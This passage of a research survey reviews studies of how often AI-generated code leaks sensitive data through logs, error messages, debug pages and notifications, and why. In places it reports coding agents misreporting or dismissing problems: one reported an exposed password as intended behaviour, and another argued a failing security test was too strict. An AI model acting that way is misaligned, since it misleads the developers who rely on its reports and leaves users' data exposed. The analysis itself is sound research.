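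Disclosure is also harder to benchmark than most attacks. Patir and colleagues chose attacks whose success would be unacceptable in any deployment, so the right result doesn't depend on who uses the program. Whether a patient number in a log is a leak depends on who reads the log. The task description could explain who the readers are, but that much detail would remind the model to protect the number. Peng and colleagues leave out such reminders but make sure that each task contains something relevant to security, such as a value that comes from a user. In a privacy task, a field named `diagnosis` might serve that purpose. Passwords would be the easiest place to start, because they should never appear in a log and a canary test for them doesn't require knowing who reads it.

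## How often generated code leaks: the measurements

None of the three benchmarks with hidden security tests gives a rate for personal data in logs. To get one, a researcher would collect many generated programs that handle sensitive values and count how many disclose such a value through a particular secondary channel. The result would be something like "12 of 100 booking functions write the diagnosis to the log". Published figures rarely take this form. Many count faults without counting the programs that contain them, and some of the most quotable numbers are for a different weakness that also involves logs.

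### Logging in generated Android apps

*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* comes closest to giving a leak rate. After analysing thousands of real apps, the researchers wrote 30 prompts for new ones, three for each of ten ways in which an app can handle more data than it needs. These include logging sensitive data, requesting unused permissions and keeping data for too long. Each prompt described the app's main functions and asked for the complete source code and configuration files. One asked for an app that shows the weather near the user's current location.

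The researchers gave the prompts to three models and to Cursor, a coding tool. They then ran the generated code through static analysis, which examines code without running it, and checked the findings by hand. To find logging faults, the analysis checks whether data from Android functions that return sensitive information reaches functions that write log lines.

| System | Logging | Transmission | Backup settings | Other seven types | All faults |
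|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | 20 | 19 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 24 | 57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4 | 1 | 28 | 26 | 59 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 28 | 25 | 57 |
| Together | 15 | 6 | 104 | 94 | 219 |

Logging accounts for 15 of the 219 faults, or 6.8 per cent. The share ranges from 3.5 per cent for Cursor to 10.9 per cent for Gemini. Quoting "46 to 59 faults" as a count of leaks through logs therefore overstates it about fifteenfold. Nearly half of the faults are backup settings that let Android back up the app's data without specifying what to leave out, which is a real privacy weakness but unrelated to logging.

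Logging's share of the faults is also not a leak rate, because it depends on how many other faults there are. If a model learned to write proper backup rules and changed nothing else, the share would rise even though its apps logged no more than before. A rate needs the number of apps with a logging fault, but the paper counts faults, and one app can have several. At most, 5 of Gemini's 30 apps (17 per cent), 2 of Cursor's 30 (7 per cent) and 15 of all 120 (12.5 per cent) had a logging fault. With only 30 apps per system, the difference between Gemini and Cursor could easily be chance.

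### Are the models worse than real apps?

The same analysis found sensitive data flowing into logs in 700 of 9,875 popular Android apps, or 7.09 per cent. These apps had 3,010 such flows, an average of 4.3 each. Two researchers checked 30 of the flagged apps and confirmed the problem in 28. They did not estimate how many leaking apps the analysis missed, because that would have meant searching the unflagged apps by hand.

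The researchers conclude that code models amplify bad practices found in real apps. The backup figures support this conclusion, but the evidence for logging is much weaker. About 46 per cent of the real apps allowed backups without any rules, while the 120 generated apps had 104 such faults, which means 87 per cent of the apps were affected if none had more than one. At most 12.5 per cent of the generated apps had logging faults, compared with 7.09 per cent of the real apps. However, three of the 30 prompts were written specifically for the logging scenario, so the sample probably contains more occasions for logging than an ordinary set of apps would.

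The two groups of apps also differ in age. Each real app had at least 10 million downloads, and its makers presumably had years to remove careless log lines, while the generated apps were first drafts. A fairer comparison would use human programmers' first drafts, but nobody publishes those in bulk. On the present evidence, generated apps log sensitive data about as often as real ones, or somewhat more often.

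### What the logging count includes and leaves out

The study's example of good practice for logs is this line:

```java
if (BuildConfig.DEBUG) {Log.d("Auth", "token=" + token);}
```

One line of code logs a token that identifies the user, but only in a debug build, which developers use for testing. The researchers treat this as acceptable because the line does nothing in the release version that customers install. A generated app that logs tokens this way would therefore count as clean. That is reasonable for a company with separate test accounts and a proper release process, but less so for someone who asks a coding agent for an app and sends the first working version to twenty friends. That version may well be a debug build, and the tokens will belong to real accounts. One of the study's own guidelines is to avoid logging credentials, with no exception for debugging, so a stricter scorer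 might have found more than 15 faults.

The definition is broad in other respects. The real apps often logged file paths. A path can contain a user's name, as in the paper's example of a folder called "Alice", but most paths reveal little about anyone. The analysis also flagged server replies, locations, device identifiers and text that users had typed. The researchers consider typed text the most dangerous of these because it may include passwords and private messages. The 7.09 per cent covers all of these, so the share of apps that log something as harmful as Maria Keller's diagnosis must be smaller.

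The analysis would miss other leaks. It can follow data only from sources on its list, and it may lose track of a value that passes through several objects. For example, if a clinic's app loaded a patient object through a library that isn't on the list and then logged it, the log would contain the diagnosis, but the app would still count as clean.

After the first round, the researchers added their coding guidelines to the prompts and generated the apps again. The number of faults fell to zero for all four systems and all ten types. The fall from 15 to zero for logging is too large to be luck, so the guidelines changed what the systems wrote. But the researchers derived both the guidelines and the scoring from the same list of ten types, so the prompts covered the same faults that the scoring counted. The result doesn't show how the guidelines would affect leaks that are not on the list.

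When a study finds no faults in 30 apps, the true rate in similar apps could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. The paper also reports no functional tests of the generated apps, so it is unclear whether any avoided a fault by leaving out a feature.

### Error messages and debug pages

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot programming tasks based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which included CWE-200, the broad entry for exposure of sensitive information. About 40 per cent of its programs contained at least one vulnerability. Other researchers later rewrote the tasks as plain-English prompts, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used 81 of these prompts to request Python code from seven AI tools.

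CodeQL, a free analysis tool that GitHub maintains, found 995 vulnerabilities in the resulting 567 snippets. CWE-200 was the most common weakness, with 381 findings, ranging from 17 for IBM's watsonx to 84 for Claude 3. Each tool wrote only 81 snippets, so at least one of Claude 3's must have contained more than one CWE-200 finding. Dividing 381 by 567 therefore doesn't give the share of snippets that leak.

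Most of the findings come from one line at the end of a program. In Flask, it typically looks like this:

```python
app.run(debug=True)
```

Debug mode accounts for 69 per cent of the CWE-200 findings, about 263. It resembles Django's `DEBUG` setting but also provides a console in the browser, where a visitor may be able to inspect the program's data and run code. Another 29 per cent, about 110, involve unfiltered exception text. Morkonda and colleagues call these "exception logs", but describe the details as reaching an attacker and recommend showing a generic message instead, so these findings are closer to CWE-209 (error messages) than to CWE-532 (log files).

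These percentages imply that at most about 46 per cent of the snippets turned on debug mode and at most about 19 per cent exposed exception text. The true shares are lower if any snippet contained more than one finding of the same kind. The figures also measure potential leaks, since a snippet with debug mode on discloses nothing until somebody deploys it unchanged and a visitor triggers an error. Even then, the exposed text may be a fragment of the program's structure or an SQL command. Whether it includes a patient's record depends on what the program was doing when it failed.

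Nine of the 81 prompts were designed to provoke CWE-200, but most of the findings came from the other 72. A developer who asks for a file upload page can therefore get code with debug mode turned on, even though the request had nothing to do with error messages.

Morkonda and colleagues also found that Amazon's CodeWhisperer never turned on debug mode, and suggest that Amazon designed it that way. It still had 35 CWE-200 findings. Without debug mode, nearly all of these must have involved exception text, and that number is at least about twice the average for the other tools. CodeWhisperer tended to write longer programs, which may have included more error handling and so more chances to make this mistake.

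The paper dates from 2026, but the tools it covers, GPT-4o and Claude 3, came out in 2024, and developers have since moved on to much stronger models. The figures are useful for showing which mistakes dominated, but not for estimating how often a current model makes them.

Other researchers have also reported these weaknesses, though far less often than injection attacks. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a literature review since extended to January 2026, lists the weaknesses that 21 studies found in generated code. Seven report CWE-200, three report CWE-215 (debugging code), two report CWE-209 and none reports CWE-532. Three report log injection, CWE-117. A weakness's absence from this list is weak evidence that models avoid it, because researchers find only what their tests and scanners look for. Basic and Giaretta don't compare rates between studies because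 the tasks, data and methods differ too much, which seems right.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran SonarQube, a commercial code scanner with about 550 default rules for Java, on five models' Java solutions to 4,442 programming tasks. The scanner reported 559 vulnerabilities, which the study sorts into types such as injection, hard-coded passwords and weak encryption. No named type covers disclosure in logs or error messages. Many of the tasks were short exercises with no users or patients, so there was little to disclose, and the missing category is almost no evidence of how the same models would write a booking system.

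### Why a log-injection rate is not a leak rate

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) tested generated code for log injection (CWE-117), which lets an attacker forge log entries, but did not measure leaks through logs. Veracode, which sells security scanners, gave more than 100 models 80 small tasks in four programming languages. Each task asked the model to complete a function, and the company's scanner then checked the code for one of four weaknesses, including log injection. On average, 55 per cent of the answers were secure. Code can be safe against forgery and still leak, as the clinic's original log line does, so a lower failure rate for log injection would not necessarily mean that patients' data was safer.

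Veracode chose weaknesses that its scanner could detect without information about the application. It left out path manipulation, for example, because a model has no way to determine which file paths are legitimate in a given application. Most disclosure through logs would be excluded for a similar reason, since a scanner can't determine who will read the log. The benchmark's design therefore makes it more likely to include log injection than disclosure through logs, regardless of how common each is.

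The company also has a commercial interest in finding insecure code, and it used its own product to evaluate the code. It publishes the general method and acknowledges that it did not test whether the code worked. The figures are probably sound for the four weaknesses it tested, but independent researchers would need the tasks and the scanner to confirm them. In its October 2025 update, the best model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 72 per cent, while most others scored between 50 and 59. Newer models had become somewhat better at avoiding SQL injection but no better at avoiding log injection.

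### Leaks in deployed applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied programs that had already reached users, which snippets and first drafts may never do. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and letting a coding agent build it with little human review. The researchers collected 9,041 such applications from GitHub, nearly all of them websites, and picked 200 at random from those open to the public. AI agents audited each one four times, and two researchers with security expertise then reviewed the findings that had passed an automated check.

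The 200 applications had 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities between them, and 182 had at least one. The results use the categories of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks in web applications. Two of these categories seem relevant here. "Security logging failures" appeared in 28.5 per cent of the applications, and "exception mishandling" appeared in 16 per cent.

Both figures include problems other than leaks, so neither is a leak rate. OWASP's logging category covers programs that record too little, such as a site that keeps no trace of failed logins, as well as programs that record passwords. Its exceptions category includes programs that keep running in an unsafe state after an error, along with those that show visitors the error's text. The paper doesn't divide the categories further. Of the 64 logging findings, 41 were in the part of the application that runs in the visitor's browser.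 Some of those may come from forgotten debugging output, but this is a guess.

The method would also tend to miss log leaks like the clinic's. An automated agent first tried to trigger each flaw from outside with a harmless probe. Two reviewers then inspected the code and the live site, and Deng and colleagues kept a finding only if both judged it exploitable. Someone on the internet cannot see a log file on the clinic's server, so a line of code that records every diagnosis there gives them nothing to exploit. The rule makes sense in a study of attacks, but it means the audit could pass an application whose logs let administrators read the medical details of all its users.

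The study did find serious exposures of personal data. In one case, a platform for healthcare providers disclosed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control, meaning the application did not properly check who was entitled to see the records. This was the most common category, found in 64 per cent of the applications. It is more serious than most log leaks, but it does not expose data through a secondary channel such as a log or error message.

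*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) analysed code from 82,843 ChatGPT conversations held in 2023 and 2024, looking for weaknesses such as poor hash functions, SQL injection and memory errors. It also found genuine access keys in 111 conversations, but in 84 of them the user had supplied the key. This finding mostly shows people pasting their keys into a chat. The study doesn't show whether the generated programs would disclose sensitive data when they ran.

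### Privacy International's health app

For *Bad Vibes*, the campaign group Privacy International tested AI coding tools by having two people build software with them. An experienced developer built a messaging server, a messaging client and a health app, and a novice built a website for reviews of hiking trails.

The health app is the most relevant because it resembles what a small clinic might commission. Its users could record their medicines, doses, blood pressure, weight and anxiety scores, and share summaries with carers. Basic functions such as registration and login worked, and administrators could protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. But the app stored passwords without a salt, the random data that makes stolen password records harder to crack. It also gave administrators access to aggregated user data by default.

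"Aggregated" could mean totals, such as the average blood pressure of all users, or a screen that combines everybody's records. The group was concerned that the app did not protect private medical information from the people running it, which suggests something closer to combined records. If so, this is the same failure as the diagnosis in the clinic's log, because the agent secured the administrator's account against outsiders but did not address how much the administrator should see.

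The messaging client shows that a working feature can hide such a failure. It first sent messages without encryption. When the developer asked for encryption, the agent eventually wrote a home-made version, then quietly removed it during later repairs. The program kept sending messages, so a user who could not read the code would have noticed nothing.

Privacy International doesn't report what the four programs wrote to their logs, error messages or notifications, and four projects would be too few to estimate a leak rate even if it did. It also names several coding tools without identifying which one built each program. The test shows that a capable developer can get a health app with overly broad access without asking for it, but not how often that happens.

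### Channels and models without a figure

Taken together, the studies leave most secondary channels unmeasured:

| Channel | Nearest figure for generated code | Why it is not a leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 2 to 5 faults in 30 Android apps per system (*Many a Little Makes a Mickle*) | Counts faults, not apps, and allows debug-only logging |
| Error messages | About 110 findings in 567 Python snippets (Morkonda and colleagues) | Counts findings from 2024 tools, mostly of technical details |
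| Debug pages | About 263 findings in the same snippets | Harmless unless someone deploys the setting |
| Analytics events | 1 or 2 transmission faults in 30 Android apps per system (*Many a Little Makes a Mickle*) | Includes unneeded data sent to any server, even the app's own |
| Push notifications | None | |
| Emails | None | |

Notifications are the most important gap. None of these studies measures how often generated code puts a diagnosis, a department or a message's text on a lock screen, and none examines the subjects or recipients of generated emails. The Android study's ten fault types include neither channel. Samarin and colleagues' research on messaging apps does not fill the gap, because companies had released those apps by early 2023.

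The figures also predate the models developers now use. The newest systems with a separate count for logging are GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version of Cursor tested with them. Deng and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 family, from mid-2026, but did not count logging separately. They took 70 vulnerabilities that agents had introduced into real applications, restored the code to its earlier state, and asked for the same feature again. With a short request in everyday language, the middle model of the family, Terra, reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (25.7 per cent). The stronger model, Sol, did so in 26.2 per cent.

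Those runs cover many kinds of vulnerabilities, and the paper gives no separate result for logs or error messages. The researchers also started from mistakes that agents had already made, so the figure of a quarter doesn't measure how often new features contain a flaw. None of the studies gives a leak rate for a model released since mid-2026, so the old numbers may no longer hold. Better models have not necessarily solved the problem, though, since Sol did no better than Terra in this test.

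A first measurement of leaks through notifications would not be difficult. A researcher could ask a model for 200 reminder functions, each for a record that includes a department and a diagnosis, run them with canary values in both fields, and count how many reminders contain one. She would need to decide beforehand whether naming the department counts as a leak, and word the requests so that they don't hint at the answer. If 20 of the 200 reminders contained a canary, the true rate for such requests would probably be between 7 and 15 per cent. This estimate would be imprecise, but it would be the first for notifications, which patients see every day.

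## Why models omit the protection, and what changes when it is requested

Better estimates of leak rates would help a clinic judge its risk, but reducing that risk requires some idea of why code models write code that leaks. Researchers have suggested four explanations. Models may imitate leaking code from their training data or from the project they are editing. They may write too many log lines, which puts more values in the log. They may be able to write the protection but do so only when a prompt asks for it. Or their training may reward them for passing tests, which gives no credit for protection that the tests don't check.

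More than one of these can be true. For example, the clinic's `log.info` line could come from a habit that is common in public code and that test-based training never corrected.

### Imitating code that already leaks

Language models learn from public code, which often logs more than it should. This explanation fits the similar logging rates of generated and real Android apps, but so would any other in which models behave like average programmers. A case where a model visibly copies public code is better evidence.

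*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes, in which a coding agent fills in missing functions, rewrites whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the program. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether it is secure.

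One scenario comes from syft, a tool that lists the components inside a piece of software. Its users can supply a signing key and a password for it, and the agent's task is to restore the nine-line structure that holds the two values. All six models in the study wrote something close to this:

```go
type attest struct {
    Key      string `yaml:"key" json:"key" mapstructure:"key"`
    Password string `yaml:"password" json:"password" mapstructure:"password"`
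}
```

The `mapstructure` label lets the program read the password from its settings. The `yaml` and `json` labels let the program write it out, so the password appears in syft's detailed diagnostic output and in the component lists that users publish. The real project fixed this by changing those two labels to `yaml:"-" json:"-"`, which makes Go skip the field when it writes output. Exposing the password this way is the same kind of mistake as logging a whole settings object at startup.

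The agents' working notes show where the labels came from. GLM-5.3 looked at neighbouring structures "to match the tag style" and found that they all used matching labels. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program, saw the two fields in the output and reported this as the intended behaviour. The instructions may have contributed to the choice of labels by mentioning that this section of the settings appears in both outputs, but they didn't specify which labels to use. GLM-5.3's version passed all 11 functional tests but failed five of the six security tests.

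Models also copy memorized code. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each model. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the flaw, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. Such copying is unusually likely on this benchmark because 115 of its 150 scenarios come from publicly documented vulnerabilities. A model working on a clinic's private booking system would have no memorized original to copy, but the system may well contain leaking code next to the function the model is writing.

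Imitation of nearby code explains the syft password well, but it doesn't seem to account for the overall results. If it were the main cause, models should do better when they write more of the program themselves. On the 52 scenarios that all six models completed at every size, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 23.1 per cent when it filled in functions to 42.3 per cent when it rebuilt a larger part. Three other models improved by less, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. These figures cover every type of weakness, not only disclosure.

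### Writing too many log lines

A model that logs more has more chances to log sensitive data. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) by coding agents and 3,276 by people in the same 81 open-source repositories. It compared logging in 77 of them, because the other four had no logging changes.

In 45 of the 77 repositories (58.4 per cent), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. Where both groups changed logging, however, agents made about 30 per cent more logging changes per 1,000 changed lines. The 30 per cent comes from a score for each repository:

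```
score = agent density / (agent density + human density)
```

A score of 0.5 means that the two are equal. The median was 0.56, and 0.56 divided by 0.44 is about 1.3.

Most of this difference seems to come from the size of the changes. Small pull requests have more log lines per 1,000 lines whoever writes them, and agents mostly make small ones. Among pull requests with more than 2,500 changed lines, the two groups' medians were 1.64 and 1.59 log statements per 1,000 lines. In the 19 repositories where agents made larger changes than people, agents added 21 per cent fewer log statements. Ouatiti and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, added superfluous log statements at a rate of nearly 83 per cent, often at the start or end of a function. That result came from a set of test examples, and the pattern is much harder to see in real projects.

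The study doesn't measure whether log statements contain sensitive values. It counts them and records their severity level, their position in the code and the length of their fixed text. These two lines would look almost the same in its data:

```python
log.info("Booking %s for %s", slot.start, patient)
log.info("Booking %s for %s", slot.start, booking_id)
```

Only the first discloses Maria Keller's diagnosis. The count also excludes plain `print` statements. An agent that logs less than a human colleague could therefore still leak more sensitive data.

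Later commits revised the logging in 77.2 per cent of the agent pull requests that had introduced logging changes, and people made 72.5 per cent of the individual revisions. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors" because they mostly fix the lines themselves rather than ask for a correction. Logging was revised slightly more often in people's own pull requests, in 81.6 per cent of cases. Only about 2 per cent of pull requests in either group received a review comment about logging. Nobody recorded how many of the revisions removed a sensitive value, so they may have been mostly about wording and noise.

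The amount of logging is the weakest of the four explanations. A single careless log line can disclose every patient's diagnosis, and agents don't clearly write more log lines than people do in comparable changes.

### Knowing the rule but not applying it

If a model writes secure code only when the prompt asks for it, it must be able to write secure code. BaxBench, a benchmark with hidden security tests, has published results for the same model under three prompts, and *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports those for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 56.1% to 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the tests check for.

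| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of the correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| A general request to follow security best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| A list of the weaknesses that the tests check | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The general request produced about four-fifths of the gain shown in the third column. Claude Opus 4.5 was evidently capable of writing safer code than it did before the prompt mentioned security. However, the share of programs that worked fell as the security instructions became more specific.

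BaxBench doesn't test for disclosure in logs or error messages, so these results may not carry over to the clinic's leaks. The newer benchmark by Wu and colleagues suggests that they don't. It groups its vulnerabilities into eight families. The following table shows five of them, with results for all six models together:

| Family | Scenarios | What the protection depends on | Working and secure |
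|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | Checks in the code at hand, such as whether a list is empty | 34.3% |
| Injection | 40 | Keeping users' text from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | 24 | Who may do what | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Which addresses or files the server must refuse to fetch | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | Which data to withhold | 0.7% |

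The last figure amounts to one success, by Claude Fable 5, in 144 attempts. About 127 of those attempts produced a working program, so nearly all the working programs had the leak.

The 99 per cent figure applies to these scenarios, not to AI-generated code in general. Each scenario starts from a program in which human developers had already made the mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases. Eight scenarios is also a very small sample. But the other families went through the same selection, and models did far better on most of them.

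Wu and colleagues argue that models often secure what they can check in the code at hand and almost never secure what depends on an unstated policy. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. Claude Fable 5 passed the command's arguments as a list, commenting "so stored fields cannot inject commands", although the instructions never mentioned injection. Four of the six models took this precaution, and the danger was visible in the line they were writing. By contrast, nothing in syft's settings structure indicates that users publish the output, so a model has to work out where the password will end up.

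The researchers then repeated the test with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3 to 38.2 per cent for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point. Information exposure still ranked near the bottom.

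Knowing the rule about disclosure therefore involves two abilities, hiding a value and noticing that a particular value needs hiding from a particular reader. These models can surely do the first, which takes a short label in the syft example. A general reminder prompts the model to use techniques it already has, but doesn't tell it who will read the log or the published file.

Human developers have similar trouble. *"Sorry for bugging you so much"* (2025) tested 30 professional developers on three privacy-sensitive programming tasks, and most of their solutions did not comply with GDPR. Participants who were reminded about privacy or could consult an expert did only slightly better. A model that imitates professional programmers would therefore learn little about privacy from them.

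### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

If success means passing functional tests, the leaking and clean booking functions earn equal rewards, but equal rewards may still favour the leak. In a simple form of this training, the model has a score for every program it could write, and a higher score makes that program more likely. Each round changes the scores as follows:

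```
change in score = p × (r − average reward)
```

Here p is the probability that the model writes the program, and r is its reward. Suppose the model writes the leaking program 60 per cent of the time, the clean one 20 per cent and a broken one 20 per cent. The leaking and clean programs both work, so each gets a reward of 1, and the broken one gets 0. The average reward is therefore 0.8.

| Version | p | r | Change in score |
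|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Clean | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Broken | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 |

The leaking version gains three times as much as the clean one, only because the model already wrote it more often. If scores are the logarithms of relative probabilities, the leaking version's share of the working programs rises from 75 to about 76.5 per cent in one round. This is only a sketch, since real training adjusts billions of shared parameters instead of one score per program, but it shows how a habit learned from public code could become stronger even if no test favours it.

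It is still a conjecture that this happens in practice. Wu and colleagues suggest that the focus on passing tests could explain their results, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways. The ranking of the families doesn't settle the question either. Functional tests may partly reward memory safety, since a missing check can crash the program during a test. But careful public code also contains such checks, so imitating it would produce much the same ranking.

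The evidence that tests overlook requirements is better. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an agent looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. By this method, 1,545 solutions (34.4 per cent) violated their task's requirements. If training uses tests with similar gaps, it will often reward incomplete work.

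For implicit requirements, which the task description doesn't state, TestJack uses the models' solutions to judge whether a reader could have inferred the requirement. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing solutions fail the new test for it. If more than half of the models skip an implicit requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the task description and doesn't count the solutions as faulty.

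Under this rule, the syft password leak would probably not count against any of the models. No instruction required them to keep the password out of the output, and all six let it through, so it would count as a fault in the instructions. Wu and colleagues count the same behaviour as six failures. TestJack's 34.4 per cent therefore excludes unstated requirements that most models fail to meet, which may include most requirements to keep data out of logs. TestJack also can't find a leak that also occurs in the reference solution, because it discards any test that the reference solution fails.

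Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement may have been clear even if many agents skipped it. Agents may recognise the requirement but leave it out because test-based rewards give no credit for it, or because the software that runs them often tells them to make minimal changes. Wu's experts found behaviour of this kind in the failed attempts they examined. Kimi-K3 treated the written instructions as complete, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it argued that the test was too strict. The instruction to make minimal changes deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer can change it without retraining the model.

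A lack of reward can't be the whole explanation, because agents also miss unstated requirements when missing them makes the solution fail. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, each with six different models, on 163 tasks from real software projects. On average, each task left between four and five important requirements unstated. One task was to stop the data tool OpenRefine from removing spaces that users wanted to keep when it imported tab-separated files. The task description didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same.

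Agents solved only 31.5 per cent of the benchmark's tasks on average. They failed most often because they missed an implicit requirement, which accounted for 24.5 to 46.0 per cent of runs. None of the benchmark's six categories of requirements is privacy, so the results don't measure how often agents miss a duty to protect data. The results do suggest that agents have difficulty inferring unstated requirements, even when they would benefit from doing so.

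Tests can also penalize protective code. Farinha found that code written to security requirements sometimes failed BaxBench's functional tests because it was stricter than the tests allowed. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with the password `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. A model trained on such tests would learn to leave those checks out. Similarly, a model trained on a test that requires the word "Oncology" in the reminder would learn to include it.

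A laboratory could test whether rewarding models for passing functional tests makes them leak more sensitive data. It would take a model that has not yet had reinforcement learning and train two copies, one on functional tests alone and the other on functional tests plus searches of the logs for planted fake secrets, known as canaries. It would then compare how often the original and each copy leak data on new tasks. If the copy trained on functional tests alone leaked more than the original, the test rewards would be part of the cause.

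### When developers ask for protection

Farinha tested what happens when a model receives specific security requirements before it writes code. His software uses the task description to select requirements from a security manual, such as returning generic error messages to the client. The software has no access to the benchmark's tests, and the requirements contain no code.

He tried this on 59 Python tasks from DualGauge and on BaxBench's 28 applications. On DualGauge, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 per cent. He also searched the generated files for protective measures, including some that the benchmarks don't test. Three of the counts bear directly on secondary channels:

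| Measure | Benchmark | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages that reveal nothing | DualGauge | 0 of 59 files | 16 of 59 files |
| A general handler for unexpected errors | BaxBench | 0 of 28 files | 25 of 28 files |
| Log hygiene | BaxBench | 1 of 28 files | 16 of 28 files |

On BaxBench, the prompt that lists the tested weaknesses produced log hygiene in only 7 files, presumably because log disclosure isn't among those weaknesses. The models evidently could write these protections but mostly didn't until prompted. The counts show only that a file contains a measure, not that the measure works, so a program with "log hygiene" could still write a diagnosis to its logs.

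However, the number of DualGauge files with structured logging, which records events as labelled fields, rose from 2 to 27. Structured logs are easier to search and filter, but code that didn't log before now does, and each new field can hold a sensitive value. A request for better logging could therefore cause a new leak unless it also specifies what to leave out.

As protective code increased, the number of DualGauge tasks that passed all functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance, and on BaxBench it rose only from 17 to 18 of 28 when the model answered without an agent. Farinha discloses that he designed the manual and the software himself, made one attempt per task, and had used 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks in trial runs while adjusting the instructions. The increase in protective code is too large to dismiss,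 but somebody else should repeat the experiment before a clinic relies on the exact figures.

Two other studies gave models very different instructions, and their results seem to conflict on whether instructions work at all. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* found no faults of any kind once its guidelines were in the prompt, while Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply with requests to add or change logging 67 per cent of the time.

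In the Android study, the researchers put the guidelines directly into the prompts for new apps, then scored the apps against the same list of faults. Ouatiti and colleagues looked at existing projects, where an instruction about logging might be one sentence in a long description of a bug. Of the 1,308 agent pull requests with a linked issue (a written task or bug report) or a file of instructions for agents, only 61 (4.7 per cent) had an instruction about logging.

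The 67 per cent non-compliance rate is based on a small part of the data. It matches the 15 instructions that came from issues, of which agents followed five. Two of the 15 were requests to remove logging. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 42 and 85 per cent. Agents followed 3 of the 11 specific instructions and 2 of the 4 vague ones, so more detailed wording didn't help in this sample, but the numbers are too small to show that detail is useless.

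Agents did even worse with instruction files, following 3 of 36 requests to add logging. But some of the agents may never have received the file. Ouatiti and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it less likely that the files were too long for the models. Some of their data come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current ones. The data also omit anything developers told the agent in a private chat.

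The type of request also matters. A model can obey "do not log credentials" by logging nothing, but a request to add a log statement requires it to put one in the right place. Ten of the instruction-file cases in Ouatiti's data show the same effect. All came from one project, which told agents to remove their debugging statements before finishing. All ten pull requests complied, but the agents may never have written any such statements.

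These results suggest that an instruction works best when it reaches the model with the task and names both the data and the channel. For the booking function, the developer could write:

```
Other companies can read our logs and analytics events.
Identify a booking there only by its booking number.
Keep every field of Patient out of logs, error messages and analytics.
Reminders may show the day and time, but not the department.
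```

This instruction tells the model who the readers are, which the code doesn't show. If told only to "make it secure", the model would have to infer this, and the results for information exposure suggest that it would usually be wrong. As with the canary test, a developer has to think of the leaks before she can write the instruction. It therefore helps most when she writes it once and the clinic's software adds it to every later task, including those from colleagues who have never thought about the log.

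## Whether code models should infer privacy obligations nobody stated

A developer who knows who reads the clinic's logs can put that into every prompt, but many developers have never thought about it. One of them asks for a function that books an appointment and sends a reminder, and all the model has to go on is a class named `Patient` with a field named `diagnosis`. Such a name is a domain cue, a sign in the request or the code that a particular obligation may apply. The argument that the model should act on it goes roughly like this:

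1. Domain cues make it probable that a duty of confidentiality applies to the program.
2. The developer would endorse the protection if someone asked her.
3. A leak is harder to undo than a redaction.
4. The model can identify the duty reliably.
5. So the model should write the protection without waiting for a request.

These premises are close to true for the diagnosis in the clinic's log. They are weaker for other data and other programs, and the objections to them affect both whether and how a model should protect data.

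### What a field name is evidence of

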